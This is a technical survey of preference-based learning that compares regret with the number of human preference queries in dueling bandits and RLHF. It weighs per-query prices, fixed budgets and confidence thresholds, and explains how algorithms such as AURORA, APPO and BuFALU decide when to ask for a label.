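Unrelated situations also multiply the number of queries needed, as they do when each query carries a penalty. If n situations are equally common and the learner divides its queries evenly among them, the total regret is T·√(n/Q). With 100 such situations, the learner has ten times as much regret as with one, for the same number of queries. Prompts to a language model are related, so a learner that generalises from one to another needs fewer queries than this formula implies.

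The lower bound establishes how the number of queries scales with regret, but it can't be used to set a query budget. For two actions, a million rounds and regret of at most about 1,400, the formula without constants gives a minimum of a million queries, but with the constants from the proof, the guaranteed minimum is fewer than 150. Wu and Sun prove that PR-LSVI achieves the same powers of T, so the exponents in the lower bound cannot be improved.

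### Where the T^(2/3) rate comes from

Sekhari and colleagues do not add regret and queries together, but their curve makes the calculation easy. If each query costs c, the learner wants to minimise

T/√Q + c·Q

One more query saves about T/(2Q^(3/2)) in regret. The learner should keep asking until this saving has fallen to c, which happens at

Q = (T/(2c))^(2/3)

The total is then about 1.89 · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The factor 1.89 is illustrative because it assumes the curve's constants are 1. The powers of c and T match those Tucker and colleagues proved for bandits with paid observations, and T^(2/3) is the rate of the "hard" class in partial monitoring.

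The folded rate is thus a single point on the curve, and the price determines which one. In the table above, the last column also gives the price at which each row is the best choice, for example 10,000 queries at a price of 0.5. Other prices lead to other points, again for a million rounds:

| Price per query (c) | Best number of queries | Regret | Query charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29,200 | 5,850 | 2,920 | 8,770 |
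| 1 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 6,300 | 18,900 |
| 10 | 1,360 | 27,100 | 13,600 | 40,700 |

At each of these points, regret is twice the query charges. If the price is below 0.0005, the learner should query in every round, as an ordinary dueling bandit does, and its regret is again of order √T.

When each query adds to the loss, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the answers are as informative as before. A given number of queries still leads to the same regret. The learner makes fewer queries because more would reduce regret by less than they add to the loss. It also queries in a smaller share of rounds as T grows. If each query adds 1 to the loss, the learner queries in 0.63% of rounds when T is a million and in 0.063% when T is a billion.

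### When the best option has a fixed lead

The curve assumes the most harmful margin for each number of queries, Q. That margin shrinks as Q grows, but the margin in a particular problem is fixed. If the best option always leads by g = 0.1, the learner can identify it after a few hundred comparisons, and neither regret nor queries need to grow much after that. If the lead is 0.01 and the learner stops after 1,000 queries, it may still choose the wrong option and incur a regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds.

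Even with a wide lead, the number of comparisons still depends slightly on T. A learner that commits with error probability δ has an expected later loss of up to about δgT, so a longer run requires a smaller δ. With δ = 1/T and g = 0.1, Wang and Ding's test needs at most 761 comparisons for a million rounds and 1,106 for a billion. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T, even T^(0.01), on every problem, then its regret and its number of queries must both eventually grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. An action that trails by Δ adds regret proportional to 1/Δ and queries proportional to 1/Δ², so queries grow much faster than regret as Δ shrinks.

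To find the best of N options, Wang and Ding run a knockout tournament. The current champion first meets a single opponent, then the winner of a group of two, then the winner of a group of four, and so on until every option has taken part. Only matches involving the best option need the correct result, so the other options can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each group's share of the permitted error is proportional to its size, which keeps the total number of comparisons proportional to N. If the learner knows that the best option beats every other by at least g, the tournament takes at most order (N/g²)·ln(1/δ) comparisons for small δ.

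Wang and Ding use a cruder measure of regret than the ones so far, because it ignores how bad an option is. *Strong regret* adds 1 for every round in which the two actions are not both the best option. After the tournament, the learner pairs the winner with itself for the rest of the run, and expected strong regret grows only as (N/g²)·ln T. The paper does not report query complexity separately, but this bound also limits it, because every comparison between two different options adds exactly 1 to strong regret and a learner can skip comparing an option with itself.

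The all-or-nothing form of *weak regret* adds 1 only if neither action in a comparison is the best option. The learner includes its favourite in almost every comparison and keeps testing challengers against it. Its expected weak regret never exceeds order N/g², however long the run, but its number of queries grows by one every round.

If the learner doesn't know g, it may need many comparisons to work out which of two nearly tied poor options is better. Wang and Ding simulated this by holding the best option's lead at 0.30 and shrinking the margins among the others. The average number of comparisons grew about 4.6-fold each time the smallest margin halved. Once that margin was 0.05 or less, the initial tournament of their regret-minimising algorithms did not finish within a million rounds. When they supplied the true lead, the limit on each test made the number of comparisons level off. Developers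 rarely know this lead in advance, so the guarantees for a known g are optimistic for most applications.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers who train language models on preferences usually don't ask for the highest reward alone. They also penalise the new policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the objective is

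expected reward − (1/η) · KL(new policy, reference policy)

A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(η·reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. It therefore changes gradually as the estimated rewards change. Without the penalty, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the learner entirely from one reply to another.

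This smoothness makes small errors much less harmful. Suppose two replies are equally good, the reference policy shows each half the time, and η is 1. A learner that overrates one reply by 0.1 shows it 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125 on the penalised objective. If it overrates the reply by 0.01, it loses about 0.0000125, a hundredth as much. Without the penalty, a learner that misjudges the difference between two replies by 0.1 can choose the worse one every time and lose almost 0.1 per round, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

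Since the error after Q queries is about 1/√Q, a loss that depends on its square is about 1/Q per round. The curve becomes R ≈ T/Q, leaving aside constants and the reward lost while querying. With a million rounds and 1,000 queries, regret is about 1,000 instead of 31,600. If each query adds c to the total, minimising T/Q + c·Q gives √(T/c) queries and a total of 2√(cT), which grows as √T instead of T^(2/3). These query counts are inferred from the size of the loss and do not appear in the two papers that establish its quadratic form.

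Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a simple algorithm has regret of order ln T under the KL penalty. In each round, it draws one reply from its current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference between them, and fits its estimates to all the preferences so far. It then adopts the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. It needs no separate bonus for exploring uncertain replies, because the penalty keeps every reply's probability within a factor of e^η of its reference probability. The loss in round t is about 1/t, which adds up to about 14 over a million rounds. But the algorithm queries in every round, so Q = T, and its low regret does not by itself show that a learner needs few queries.

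Their result for a fixed collection of answers is more informative about query counts. Order 1/ε preference labels are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, whereas learning without the penalty generally takes order 1/ε². A learner could collect Q labels, commit to the resulting policy, and lose about 1/Q in each later round, consistent with the T/Q curve. The saving depends heavily on a strong penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of labels sufficient to guarantee success contains the factor η·e^(2η), so weakening the penalty by raising η from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 15,000. In their simulations, with six actions and η = 1, the simple algorithm had slightly higher regret than algorithms with exploration bonuses. They did not test whether the simple algorithm could skip queries.

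Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove the quadratic bound for every *strongly convex* penalty, not just the KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards at least as sharply as some quadratic function. They also allow cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Their regret measures how far the first policy falls short on the penalised objective against its strongest opponent.

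One of their algorithms, explore-then-commit, chooses varied pairs of replies for a preset T₀ rounds, then fits a policy to the answers and keeps it. If only T and η vary, its regret is at most of order √(ηT) or T^(2/3), whichever is smaller. Both rates follow from the curves above. Each of the T₀ exploratory rounds may lose a constant amount. With a strong penalty, the later rounds lose about T/T₀, and the sum T₀ + T/T₀ is smallest when T₀ is √T. With a very weak penalty, they lose about T/√T₀, and the sum T₀ + T/√T₀ is smallest when T₀ is of order T^(2/3). This second sum has the same form as the folded objective with a weight of 1 on each query, since each exploratory round loses a fixed amount of reward. For a million rounds, leaving out other factors, the penalty improves the rate only if η is below about 100.

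In the setting that Lee and colleagues study, an answer arrives in every round, so formally Q = T for this algorithm too. But explore-then-commit fits its policy to the first T₀ answers and ignores the rest. A version that stopped asking after T₀ rounds would choose the same replies and make about √T queries under a strong penalty. That count is an inference from the algorithm's steps, since Lee and colleagues prove no bound on queries. Their regret bound also requires T to be at least of order d⁵, where d is the number of features describing each reply. With 100 features, that is about ten billion rounds.

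The T/Q and T/√Q curves are not directly comparable, because one measures regret on the penalised objective and the other measures regret on reward alone. Suppose one reply is better than another by 0.1 and the reference policy shows both equally often. With η = 1, the best penalised policy shows the better reply only 52.5% of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but its regret on reward alone is about 47,500 over a million rounds. Raising η to 50 reduces that regret to about 670, but the factor e^η in Wu and colleagues' regret bound then exceeds 10^21.

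## Reasons for and against counting queries separately

The curve R = T/√Q gives the least regret for each number of queries, but a researcher still has to decide how to score an algorithm near that curve. Ji and colleagues score theirs on regret and query complexity separately. They contrast this with Tucker and colleagues' practice of subtracting c from the reward for each query, but only in one sentence, and they don't defend their choice.

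Earlier researchers had made the same choice. Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, described the labels a learner requests and the mistakes it makes as a "two-dimensional loss". *Cheap Bandits*, a 2015 paper on learners that incur a cost when they sense their surroundings, reports regret and sensing cost separately. Its algorithm has regret of the same order as the older SpectralUCB, but its sensing cost is lower by an amount proportional to T, which a comparison of regret alone would not show.

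### When nobody knows the price

The most practical reason for two measures is that c is often unknown. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) argues that converting the cost of a query into units of reward is often infeasible. Its example is a recommendation service whose users find requests for feedback annoying. The service has no clear way to express that annoyance in the units it uses for good recommendations.

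Labels that cost money raise a similar problem, although neither paper discusses it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of one unit of reward means that people prefer the better reply about 73% of the time. Annotators charge in dollars, and converting dollars into units of reward requires deciding what such an improvement in one reply is worth. The losses also fall on different people, since users receive the worse replies, the developer pays for the labels, and annotators do the work. Adding these losses into a single total means treating a loss to one group as interchangeable with a loss to another.

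Even if the price of a query is known, it can change. A developer might design an algorithm while specialists are judging the replies and later switch to cheaper annotators. With separate totals, anyone can recalculate R + cQ at the new price c, and the result may reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Suppose that over a million rounds algorithm A has a regret of 1,000 and queries every time, while algorithm B has a regret of 10,000 and makes 10,000 queries. A has the lower combined total if c is below 1/110, and B has the lower total if c is above it.

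| Price per query (c) | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 10,010 | A |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 10,100 | B |
| 0.1 | 101,000 | 11,000 | B |
| 1 | 1,001,000 | 20,000 | B |

B has 9,000 more regret than A but makes 990,000 fewer queries, so their totals are equal when c, the weight on each query, is 9,000/990,000, or about 0.009. A is better when c is lower than this, and B is better when it is higher.

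*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation of 100,000 rounds with two arms, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. The paper's algorithm, BuFALU, had about four times the regret of the alternatives but made only about 1/150 as many queries. When each query was counted as more than 0.0025 units of regret, a quarter of one percent of the best arm's reward, BuFALU had the lowest total. The advantage disappeared when a second arm with a constant reward of 1 was added. No number of observations can show that one of two equal arms is better, so BuFALU kept querying and finished with the same regret and the same number of queries as the others.

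A reader can compute a total from separate figures for regret and queries, but cannot recover those figures from the total. If a paper reports a total of 12,000 at a price of 0.1 per query, the algorithm might have had a regret of 2,000 with 100,000 queries, or a regret of 11,000 with 10,000 queries. At a price of 1, the first run would total 102,000 and the second 21,000, and a reader who has only the original total cannot tell which applies.

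Recalculating the total for a different query weight does not re-tune the algorithm, however. If each query adds 10 to the total, algorithm B's total is 110,000, but on the illustrative curve a learner tuned for this weight would make about 1,360 queries and reach a total of 40,700. The regret and query count from one run are enough to calculate that run's total at any weight. To show what the algorithm could do at each weight, its designers need to run it with several settings and report both numbers for each setting.

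Moderate errors in c, the weight given to each query, raise the total only slightly, which also weakens the case against fixing c in advance. On the regret curve T/√Q, a learner that uses twice the true weight ends up with a total 5% above the best possible, and one that uses half the true weight ends up 6% above it. An error by a factor of ten raises the total by 51% if the assumed weight is too high and by 86% if it is too low. A developer who can estimate c to within a factor of two therefore loses little by combining regret and queries into a single total.

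These percentages assume a charge low enough for the learner to make many queries. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting a person adjust the charge when the burden of querying changes during a run, though this would not help with burdens that nobody can express as reward.

### A √T rate may hide a query in every round

Separate measures can mislead a reader who looks at only one of them. Such a reader could mistake regret of order √T for an improvement on the T^(2/3) rate of the folded objective, which includes queries as well as regret.

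When its threshold is zero, Ji and colleagues' algorithm queries in every round and has regret of order d√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With d = 1 and the constants left out, regret over a million rounds is 1,000. Counting each query as 0.1 units of regret adds 100,000, for a total of 101,000. A learner that chose its number of queries to minimize this total would have more regret, about 5,850, but a lower total, about 8,770.

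The same caution applies to AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues. Its regret bound is of order min(√T, d/Δ) and its query bound is of order min(T, d²/Δ²), where d is now the eluder dimension and Δ is the gap. Apart from constants and logarithms, both bounds switch terms at the same point, because d/Δ exceeds √T exactly when d²/Δ² exceeds T. So whenever √T is the smaller term in the regret bound, the query bound allows a query in every round, although AURORA may make fewer in practice.

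Merlis and colleagues point out that if a learner keeps making unnecessary queries, even a tiny fixed penalty per query adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With a penalty of 0.001, a learner that queries every round and has regret of √T would accumulate about 31,600 in regret and a million in query penalties over a billion rounds.

### Ranking algorithms with two numbers

The obvious drawback of separate measures is that they often fail to rank two algorithms. An algorithm with both lower regret and fewer queries is better regardless of how much weight a query is given relative to regret. Otherwise, as with A and B, the two totals alone don't determine which is better. A developer who needs to choose one algorithm still has to compare them, and a benchmark with no overall score makes it easy for each team to emphasise the measure on which it did well.

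This is a fair complaint about papers that report only the two numbers. But a single score would settle the choice between A and B only for readers who share the weight it gives each query relative to regret. It is more useful to report the break-even weight, as Merlis and colleagues did with their figure of 0.0025. Many readers who can't name an exact weight can still say whether it lies above or below such a figure.

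With three or more algorithms, comparing totals across prices can also rule out some that comparing regret and queries directly cannot. Suppose algorithm C has a regret of 8,000 and makes 600,000 queries. It has less regret than B and makes fewer queries than A, so neither is better than C on both measures. But A has a lower total than C at every price below 0.0175, and B does at every price above about 0.0034, so C never has the lowest total.

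C could still be the right choice for a developer who has at most 700,000 labels, because A would exceed that limit and C has less regret than B. The separate totals show this, but C would not have the best folded score at any single price. If the limit only had to hold on average over many runs, the developer could do better by choosing between A and B at random. Choosing A about 60% of the time would average 600,000 queries and a regret of about 4,600.

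### Setting a limit implies a price

A second objection is that reporting queries separately only postpones the decision about how much regret a query is worth. Somebody still has to decide when the learner stops asking. On the curve, stopping at Q queries implies a weight of c = T/(2Q^(3/2)) per query, the regret that one more query would save. A developer who stops at 10,000 queries in a million rounds is therefore treating each query as equivalent to 0.5 units of regret.

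Calculating the implied exchange rate between regret and queries can expose a poor division of queries. Suppose two products each serve a million users and measure reward on the same scale. One team gets 10,000 queries and the other gets 1,000. The implied rates are 0.5 and about 16 units of regret per query. Moving 1,000 queries from the first team to the second would raise the first team's regret by about 540 and cut the second team's by about 9,300. Setting the two budgets separately would hide this gain, whereas using a common rate would lead both teams to the same number of queries.

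The counterargument is that the implied value of a query is only as reliable as the curve it comes from. That curve describes the hardest gaps, and if the best option is well ahead, the 10,000th query is worth almost nothing. The developer doesn't know the gap in advance, so they can treat 0.5 only as the value of another query in a hard case, not as an estimate for their own.

The value of a query also depends on what the answer reveals. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a query that identifies the best action for the current round before the learner acts. With k such queries over T rounds and no other feedback, regret is at most of order T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller, for large enough k and ignoring logarithms. At a million rounds and 10,000 queries, both expressions equal 10,000, but one more query lowers the first by about 0.5 and the second by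 about 2. The regret saved by one more query can therefore differ by a factor of four at the same regret and query count.

Helmbold and Panizza tried to estimate the value of a label directly. In their problem, a learner predicts a series of yes-or-no labels with advice from N "experts" (prediction rules), one of which is always right. A mistake counts only if the learner did not request that label. They prove that an adversary can force any learner that follows the majority of the experts not yet ruled out to make at least 2T/(9L) mistakes on average over T rounds, where L is the learner's expected number of requests and is at most N/3. For a million rounds, this lower bound is about 222 mistakes with 1,000 labels and 111 with 2,000, so the second thousand labels lower it by about 0.11 mistakes each. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 lowers it by only about 0.03 per label. Because the value of a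 label falls as the learner requests more of them, no single value per label can describe the whole curve.

### Knowing when to stop

Another advantage of the folded objective is that its per-query penalty, c, leads directly to a stopping rule. Krueger and colleagues' learner should query whenever the *expected value of sample information*, the average improvement in later choices from one more observation, is greater than c. Separate bounds on regret and query complexity do not provide such a rule on their own.

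BuFALU shows that a learner can also stop querying without a per-query penalty. It keeps a *confidence interval* for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true average reward.

1. It takes as its default the arm whose interval has the highest lower end.
2. It finds the rival whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. If the rival's upper end is no higher than the default's lower end, the default is very probably best, and BuFALU plays it without a query.
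4. Otherwise, it considers whichever of the two arms has the wider interval. If that arm's upper end is more than ε above the default's lower end, BuFALU plays that arm and queries its reward. If not, it plays the default without a query.

Merlis and colleagues prove that when BuFALU skips a query, the default arm is, with high probability, at most ε worse than the best arm, where ε is the loss per round that the developer is willing to risk.

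Many developers would find it easier to state a tolerable loss per round than to put a price on a label. When one arm is clearly best, Step 3 needs neither, since it stops the queries once the evidence has settled the choice. But if several arms are equally good, their intervals never separate, and only ε can stop the queries. Someone has to set ε, so the objection about implied prices applies to it too. The reply to the stopping argument therefore only partly succeeds, because some equivalent of a price is still needed when the best options are close.

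### A fixed budget of queries

In a third formulation, the developer sets a budget B, the maximum number of queries the learner may make, and the learner tries to keep its regret low within that limit. The developer doesn't have to decide how much regret each query is worth. A budget suits projects where the money for labels or the annotators' time is fixed in advance.

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005), which follows work by Helmbold and Panizza, gives upper and lower bounds of the same order for this problem. The learner chooses among N actions while an adversary decides the outcomes. A query reveals the outcome of the round, and the learner can then calculate the loss of every action, including those it did not choose, so one query is much more informative than a preference between two actions.

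Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give a simple algorithm. In each round, the learner tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability B/T, and it queries only on heads. It divides each loss it observes by B/T, so that the losses from the few queried rounds add up, on average, to the losses over all rounds. It then lowers the weight of each action according to its estimated loss, and it picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With suitable settings, its expected regret is at most

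T·√(2·ln N / B)

With two actions, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, that is about 11,800. They also prove that with two actions, any algorithm within the budget has a regret of at least 0.14·T/√B against some sequence of outcomes, which is 1,400 in this example. (The coin produces B queries on average and can exceed the budget, but a slightly lower probability of heads makes that very unlikely.)

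A learner facing an adversary must choose at random when to query, because an adversary that could predict the queries could make the unqueried rounds misleading. This may waste queries, since the learner asks as often about settled questions as about open ones. Dividing the bound by T shows that average regret per round depends on the number of labels, not the number of rounds. That average approaches zero as T grows if the number of queries grows slightly faster than log T · log log T.

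Efroni and colleagues study budgets for bandits, where a query reveals only the reward of the action just taken. The rewards are random draws from fixed distributions. With A actions and a budget of B available from the start, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least

(1/140) · T·√(A/B)

as long as B is at least A. Their algorithm matches this rate, apart from constants and logarithms. A larger number of actions does more damage here than in the previous problem, because each query covers a single action. With 100 actions, √A is 10, while √(2·ln N) is about 3. A preference query resembles the bandit case in this respect, since it gives no direct information about actions outside the pair.

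The simplest way to use a budget is to query whenever some of it remains. Efroni and colleagues show that this works well if situations arrive at random and nobody adjusts the budget in response to what the learner does. Otherwise it can fail badly. In one of their examples, there are two situations and the budget grows by one query in about half of the rounds. An adversary presents the first situation whenever a new query becomes available and the second at all other times. The learner uses every query on the first situation and learns nothing about the second, so its expected regret is at least T/4.

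Their remedy, *confidence-budget matching*, is to query only if the confidence interval for the chosen action is wider than α/√B, where α depends on the problem and B is the query budget. In an ordinary bandit, this in effect reserves an equal share of the budget for each action. With 10 actions and 10,000 queries, each action gets up to about 1,000. The learner stops querying actions it has already estimated precisely and saves queries for the others, whatever order the situations arrive in.

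The method also handles a budget that grows during the run, as when annotators work a fixed number of hours each week. If the learner receives one query for every ten rounds, its regret still grows as √T and is only about √10, or 3.2, times what it would be with a query in every round. But if all the queries arrive at the end of the run, they come too late to prevent the regret.

### Three settings for one curve

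A price, a budget and a threshold can all lead to the same tradeoff. Suppose a learner queries until its uncertainty about the difference between two options falls to ε. This uncertainty is about 1/√Q after Q queries, so the learner makes about 1/ε² queries and then loses up to ε per round. Its regret is about εT, which again equals T/√Q. Substituting Q = 1/ε² into the implied price gives c = Tε³/2. For a million rounds, with constants left out, the three settings correspond as follows:

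| Price (c) | Budget (B) | Threshold (ε) | Regret (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.016 | 100,000 | 0.0032 | 3,160 |

Each row describes one learner in three ways, but the match holds only for this horizon and for the hardest gap. If the run instead lasted ten million rounds, a learner with a price of 0.5 would make about 46,400 queries and have a regret of about 46,400. One with a fixed budget of 10,000, or a fixed threshold of 0.01, would still make 10,000 queries, and its regret would rise to 100,000. The learner with a price makes more queries when the run is longer because each answer is useful for more rounds, but the developer then has to pay for more labels.

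The settings also differ when a problem is easier than expected. Merlis and colleagues, who had all worked on confidence-budget matching, criticise hard budgets because they encourage a learner to use every query it is allowed. If the budget is generous enough, confidence-budget matching queries in every round, even after one arm has clearly won. BuFALU can treat the budget as a ceiling. Its ε then shrinks as the budget grows, which keeps the total to at most B queries plus one per arm, while step 3 lets the learner stop querying much earlier. When there is a single best arm, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of T.

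A developer can't simply set a logarithmic budget in advance, because the number of queries needed also depends on the gap, which the developer does not know. Merlis and colleagues give an example with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a total budget of ln T, shared equally among the arms. If the inferior arms trail the best one by 0.1, their bound allows regret to grow in proportion to T for about 70 billion rounds, because the learner doesn't have enough answers to tell the arms apart until then.

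## Algorithms for single decisions: when to ask and when to act

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, does not require the developer to set a price, a budget or a tolerance. It queries a preference only while more than one action could still be the best. Ji and colleagues' algorithm, APPO, compares its uncertainty with a threshold, and the developer must know the gap Δ to set that threshold. Both algorithms are for problems in which an action does not affect which situations arrive later.

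### How AURORA decides whether to ask

AURORA starts from a class of possible preference functions, each giving the lead of one action over another on a scale from −1 to 1, and assumes that the true one is among them. The learner also runs an *online regression oracle*, a prediction method that makes a forecast for each queried pair before the answer arrives and uses the answer to improve later forecasts. Any method will do if its total prediction loss never exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than a known amount. Each round then has four steps:

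1. For every function, the learner adds up the squared differences from the oracle's forecasts over all the pairs it has asked about. It keeps the function if the sum is at most a limit β. The functions it keeps form the *version space*.
2. It finds the action that each remaining function ranks first in the current situation. These actions are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, the learner plays it as both actions and makes no query.
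4. If there are several, the learner draws two actions at random from the candidates, plays them and asks which is better.

Sekhari and colleagues set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays in the version space for the whole run. In that case, if only one candidate action remains, it must be the best action, because the true function ranks the best action first.

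Suppose the recipe website shows phone readers only the short and medium versions. The short version leads by 0.3, but the learner's remaining functions put the lead anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5. Some of them rank the medium version first, so the learner makes a query. After more answers, the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.4. The size of the lead is still uncertain, but every remaining function ranks the short version first, so the learner shows it without making another query.

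If the website also offers the long version, the learner can stop comparing it as soon as no remaining function ranks it first. The learner doesn't need to know how far behind the long version is, or whether it beats the medium one on some other device. Near-ties between poor options slowed the tournaments of Wang and Ding, but here they stop mattering once neither option is a candidate.

The proof's value for the limit β is large. With the straight-line link function, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, it is at least about 2,470. Two functions can differ by at most 2 on any pair, so one answer adds at most 4 to a function's sum. The learner must therefore make more than 600 queries before it can discard any function, and it needs about 247,000 to discard one that differs from the forecasts by 0.1 on every query.

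### Which pair AURORA asks about

When several candidates remain, the learner calculates a width, w, the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about one candidate's lead over another. In the recipe example, w is 0.6 when the lead could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. No candidate can trail the best action by more than w, because some remaining function ranks it first. If its true shortfall were more than w, that function and the true one would disagree by more than w.

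Adding up w over the queried rounds therefore gives a cautious estimate of the regret so far. While this total is below √(AT/β), where A is the number of actions, the learner draws its two actions uniformly from the candidates, which is a good way to gather information. Once the total reaches that level, the learner switches for the rest of the run to *inverse-gap weighting*, which favours actions with high estimates. If preferences come from rewards, every action other than the current favourite gets the probability

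1 / (A + γ · estimated shortfall)

and the favourite gets the rest. With two actions and γ = 100, an action that seems to trail by 0.2 has a 4.5% chance on each draw, while one that seems to trail by 0.02 has a 25% chance.

Sekhari and colleagues show that under inverse-gap weighting, an action's expected loss in a round is at most of order γ times the expected squared error of the forecast, plus A/γ. The squared errors sum to about β over the run, so the total loss is at most about γβ + AT/γ. If γ is √(AT/β), the two terms are equal and their sum is of order √(ATβ), which grows with T at the same rate as in an ordinary dueling bandit.

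With the constants from the proof, the uniform draws may end very early. For two actions, a million rounds and β = 2,470, the learner switches when the estimated regret reaches about 28. If the functions initially disagree by the full width of 2, that takes 15 queries, and the learner cannot discard any function until hundreds of queries later.

Some of AURORA's queries also provide no information. It draws the two actions independently, so it may draw the same one twice and ask a person to compare an option with itself. With two candidates, this happens in half of the queries under uniform draws, and in about 91% under inverse-gap weighting when the estimated shortfall is 0.2 and γ is 100. Every function gives such a pair a lead of zero, so the answer cannot rule any function out. A developer could skip these queries, although the published query count includes them.

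### Why the queries run out

Whenever AURORA asks, the width w is at least Δ, meaning that at least two of its remaining functions disagree by Δ or more. More than one candidate action remains when it asks, so some remaining function ranks an action other than the best one first. The best action's lead over this rival is zero or negative under that function, but at least Δ under the true function, which is also in the version space.

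The eluder dimension limits how often disagreements of that size can occur. Write E for its value at tolerance Δ. Theorem 1 of Sekhari and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out constants and logarithms, AURORA's totals are at most of order

regret: min( √(ATβ), A²β²E/Δ )

queries: min( T, A³β³E²/Δ² )

These powers come from a short calculation. During the uniform draws, the learner picks the pair with the widest disagreement at least once every A² queries on average. The eluder dimension limits such picks to about βE/Δ², so the learner makes at most about A²βE/Δ² queries. Adding up the widths in those rounds gives an estimated regret of at most about A²βE/Δ.

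If √(AT/β) is larger than this estimate, the switch to inverse-gap weighting never happens, and those totals are final. If the switch does happen, √(AT/β) is at most A²βE/Δ. Squaring and rearranging gives T ≤ A³β³E²/Δ², which also limits the number of queries, since a learner cannot make more than T. Multiplying the same condition by β gives the regret term, A²β²E/Δ.

The query bound is therefore a little misleading for long runs. For two actions, β = 10, E = 10 and Δ = 0.1, A³β³E²/Δ² is 80 million, ignoring constants. The theorem allows a query in every round if the run is shorter than 80 million rounds. In a longer run, the learner never reaches the switch, and the calculation for uniform draws limits it to about 40,000 queries. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved.

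The factor of A³ might also be reducible, since their lower bound contains only one factor of A. With ten actions, the upper bound contains a factor of 1,000 and the lower bound a factor of 10. Sekhari and colleagues had earlier designed a similar algorithm for learners that see rewards directly, and its bound grows somewhat more slowly with A. They attribute the difference to having to choose pairs of actions, of which there are A², and leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

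### When some situations are nearly tied

AURORA can run unchanged when there is no positive gap across all situations. Its guarantee then depends on T_ε, the number of rounds in which the best action leads the runner-up by at most ε. Theorem 3 replaces the gap-dependent terms with

regret: T_ε·β + A²β²E/ε

queries: T_ε²·β/A + A³β³E²/ε²

The limits of √(ATβ) on regret and T on queries still apply. The bounds hold for every ε at once, so the developer can use the most favourable value to calculate the guarantee, and the learner does not need that value as an input.

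The query bound grows with the square of T_ε, so it guarantees a saving only when near-ties are rare. If A, β and E are all 1 and 1% of a million rounds involve near-ties, T_ε is 10,000 and its square is 100 million, far more than the number of rounds. For the bound to guarantee any saving here, fewer than 1,000 of the million rounds can involve near-ties.

Whether that is realistic depends on how rare small gaps are. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about εT rounds have a gap below ε, and the bound is ε²T² + 1/ε². No choice of ε brings this below T, so the theorem does not rule out a query in every round. If small gaps are rarer, so that only ε²T rounds have a gap below ε, the best ε for a million rounds is about 0.01, which gives about 100 near-ties and a bound of about 20,000 queries. A developer handling prompts as varied as those sent to a chatbot would need evidence of how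 common small gaps are before relying on the guarantee.

AURORA queries whenever the best action is uncertain, however small the possible loss. If one action's lead over the other could be anywhere between −0.001 and 0.001, AURORA still queries, even though a mistake would lose almost nothing. The tolerance in Merlis and colleagues' BuFALU avoids such queries, and APPO's threshold has a similar effect.

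### How APPO decides whether to ask

Ji and colleagues assume that rewards are linear. Each action a in situation x has a list of d known features, φ(x, a), such as the length of a reply or a score for its politeness. The action's reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the learner has to find the d weights.

APPO measures its uncertainty about a pair by how much its past queries reveal about the pair's difference in features. With a single feature and standard settings, the uncertainty about a pair that differs by 1 is 1/√(1 + n) after n queries about such pairs. It starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after three queries and to 0.1 after 99. With many features, queries reduce uncertainty mainly in the directions they have tested. If the learner has often compared long replies with short ones, but never polite replies with rude ones, it is certain about the weight on length and uncertain about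 the weight on politeness. The formula is

u(a, b) = √( (φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_a − φ_b) )

where the d × d matrix Σ records the feature differences of all the pairs the learner has asked about.

A round goes as follows:

1. The learner fits the weights to the answers it has received so far.
2. It draws the second action, b, uniformly from all actions.
3. For each action a, it calculates an optimistic lead over b. This is the estimated lead plus β·u(a, b), up to a maximum of 2. Here β is a *confidence radius*, which is different from AURORA's β, and it is large enough that the optimistic lead is very probably at least as high as the true one.
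4. It takes the action with the highest optimistic lead as its first action.
5. If the uncertainty of this pair is at most a threshold Γ, the learner plays the pair without asking.
6. Otherwise, it draws a new first action from its current policy, asks which of the two actions is better, and updates Σ. It also updates the policy by multiplying each action's probability by e^(η × optimistic lead) and rescaling, where η is a learning rate.

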